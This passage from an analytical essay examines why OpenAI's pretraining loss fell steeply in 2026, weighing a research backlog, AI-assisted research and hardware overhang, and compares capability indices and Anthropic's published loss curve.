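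gw's evidence for a backlog of research is a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about a model with the internal name Spud. As gw reports it, Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Executives like to make new models sound momentous, and the remark doesn't say how much of the research concerned pretraining. But Brockman was talking about a model from around March 2026, months before the public saw the loss figures, so he wasn't trying to explain the curve.

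The dates fit fairly well. gw places Spud close to the bend in METR's chart and guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, produced the Navier–Stokes result. That leaves five or six months between Spud and the later model. By outside estimates, the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up again, perhaps with overlapping runs. However, Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3, released in February. If Spud came a month later, it can't have started the fall in loss, although GPT-5.3 may have used some of the same research.

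The hardware overhang is the weakest part of gw's account. It requires OpenAI to have had enough computing power ready for several larger runs in quick succession, which gw infers mostly from how quickly the models arrived. OpenAI might instead have taken chips away from RL or from serving customers. Either explanation would count as delayed scaling, but OpenAI would have had a one-time stock to use up only if the capacity had been unused.

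### Did AI do some of the research?

AI is unlikely to have started the fall in pretraining loss. If a large training run takes three to four months, OpenAI must have settled the main design of a model released in February 2026 during 2025. The steep rise in OpenAI's use of AI coding tools came later, during 2026.

OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) four days before the loss data. Its usage figures don't show who came up with improvements to pretraining, so they don't rule out that AI contributed to GPT-6 or GPT-6.2.

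Pachocki's forecast suggests that AI had not yet transformed pretraining research. He wrote that fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive in an avalanche, like the recent one in mathematics, as soon as 2027. As OpenAI's chief scientist, he knows where the improvements of 2026 came from. If AI had already produced most of them, it would be odd for him to describe the avalanche as a future possibility.

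Delayed human work therefore best explains the bend in the loss curve. AI assistance may explain some of the slope after the bend, and its contribution probably grew over the year. gw's account is also consistent with a breakthrough by human researchers. Two years of research could have produced one idea as important as the Transformer or hundreds of small refinements, and the loss curve would look the same.

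### Why capability scores did not bend

METR finds no break in the ECI or in its own index, the MCI, that matches the fall in loss. Benchmark scores should have shown one if the fall had made OpenAI's models improve seven times as fast at everything. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest a reason in a research note of 5 December. Techkoll describes their explanation as a hypothesis that METR has reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports.

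They think models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use many output tokens. A benchmark usually lets a model write a long chain of reasoning, in which it can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. A model can get much better at this without its base model's loss improving. OpenAI's post says reasoning in writing does not lower the loss.

Suppose a company's ECI score rises by 14 points a year. In 2025, better use of reasoning might supply 12 of those points and pretraining 2. In 2026, reasoning might supply 4 and pretraining 10. Pretraining loss would then fall much faster in 2026, while ECI kept rising at the same rate. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's ECI scores and loss have also moved separately. nostalgebraist dates the acceleration in OpenAI's ECI scores to 2024, when its loss was almost flat.

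Lorica's example of GPT-4o and o3 gives an idea of how much loss can leave out. The two models are 22 ECI points apart, and at the pace reached in 2024, the field's best score took about a year and a half to rise that much. Someone who followed only the loss would have missed the whole gain. The gap doesn't measure the effect of RL alone, because Epoch AI lists other changes from the same months.

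A given loss also doesn't guarantee a given ability. OpenAI associates a loss of 0.76 with new mathematics, but the models that produced the proofs had also been through RL, and thousands of agents sometimes worked on one problem. A base model with the same loss and poorer RL might have proved nothing new. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had "predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the vertical axis of OpenAI's chart. Until someone does, the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an informed guess about when to expect the next abilities.

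### Anthropic's own curve

On 4 December, Anthropic published its pretraining loss in reply. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and the Kaplan scaling rule is named after him.

METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the bend is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies tested their models on different texts, so the levels aren't directly comparable. The shapes of the curves are easier to compare, and they favour gw's view. Anthropic had not stalled, so it had less to catch up on, and its curve bent less.

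A backlog peculiar to OpenAI can't explain the slight bend in Anthropic's trend. AI assistance or faster growth in pretraining compute might have caused it, or it might be chance, since there are only a few models. The bend is modest evidence against the idea that late RL explains all of Anthropic's recent speed-up, because RL should hardly affect pretraining loss.

Kaplan's main objection to using loss as a measure is that large-scale RL greatly improved scores such as the ECI but barely changed loss. Anthropic also sees two dangers in limiting only pretraining. Companies would have a reason to push RL harder, although RL has its own alignment problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, then apply them all at once when the limit ended.

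That would reproduce the pattern gw describes at OpenAI. The loss would stay flat during the pause and then drop steeply, even if research had continued at a constant pace. A regulator who watched only the loss would see no progress until the pause ended.

### What should happen to the next models?

If OpenAI has been working through a backlog, its loss should soon fall more slowly. On the illustrative scaling curve, with E at 0.5 and effective compute growing 12-fold a year, a loss of 0.76 would fall by about 0.08 over the following year, half the 2026 rate.

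If AI-driven research has taken over, the fall could continue at 0.156 a year or get steeper. Another year at that pace would take about 450 times as much effective compute on the same curve. Two years of stored human work would be a poor explanation for a further gain of that size.

The next model alone won't show whether the fall was a breakthrough or delayed work, because OpenAI already has an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, and gw's account is consistent with several more steps of scaling before the backlog runs out. A loss of 0.70 in 2027 wouldn't help much either, since getting there from 0.76 would take about five months at the 2026 rate and about eight at the ordinary rate. gw also gives no date by which the backlog should run out, so someone who accepts the account could attribute another fast year to a larger backlog than expected.

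Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of time. If the newer models lie on the same curve as the older ones, OpenAI simply trained bigger models. If their loss is below that curve, methods or data improved. But that chart couldn't separate new research from old research that OpenAI had only just applied at full scale.

The dates of small experiments could show whether the later gains came from delayed work or mainly from AI. Researchers normally try a method on small models before using it in an expensive training run. OpenAI could list the improvements in GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 and state when each first worked in a small test, and whether a person or an agent proposed it. On gw's account, most of the dates would be spread over 2024 and 2025. If AI was the main cause, the dates would cluster in 2026, and agents would have proposed a growing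 share of the improvements.
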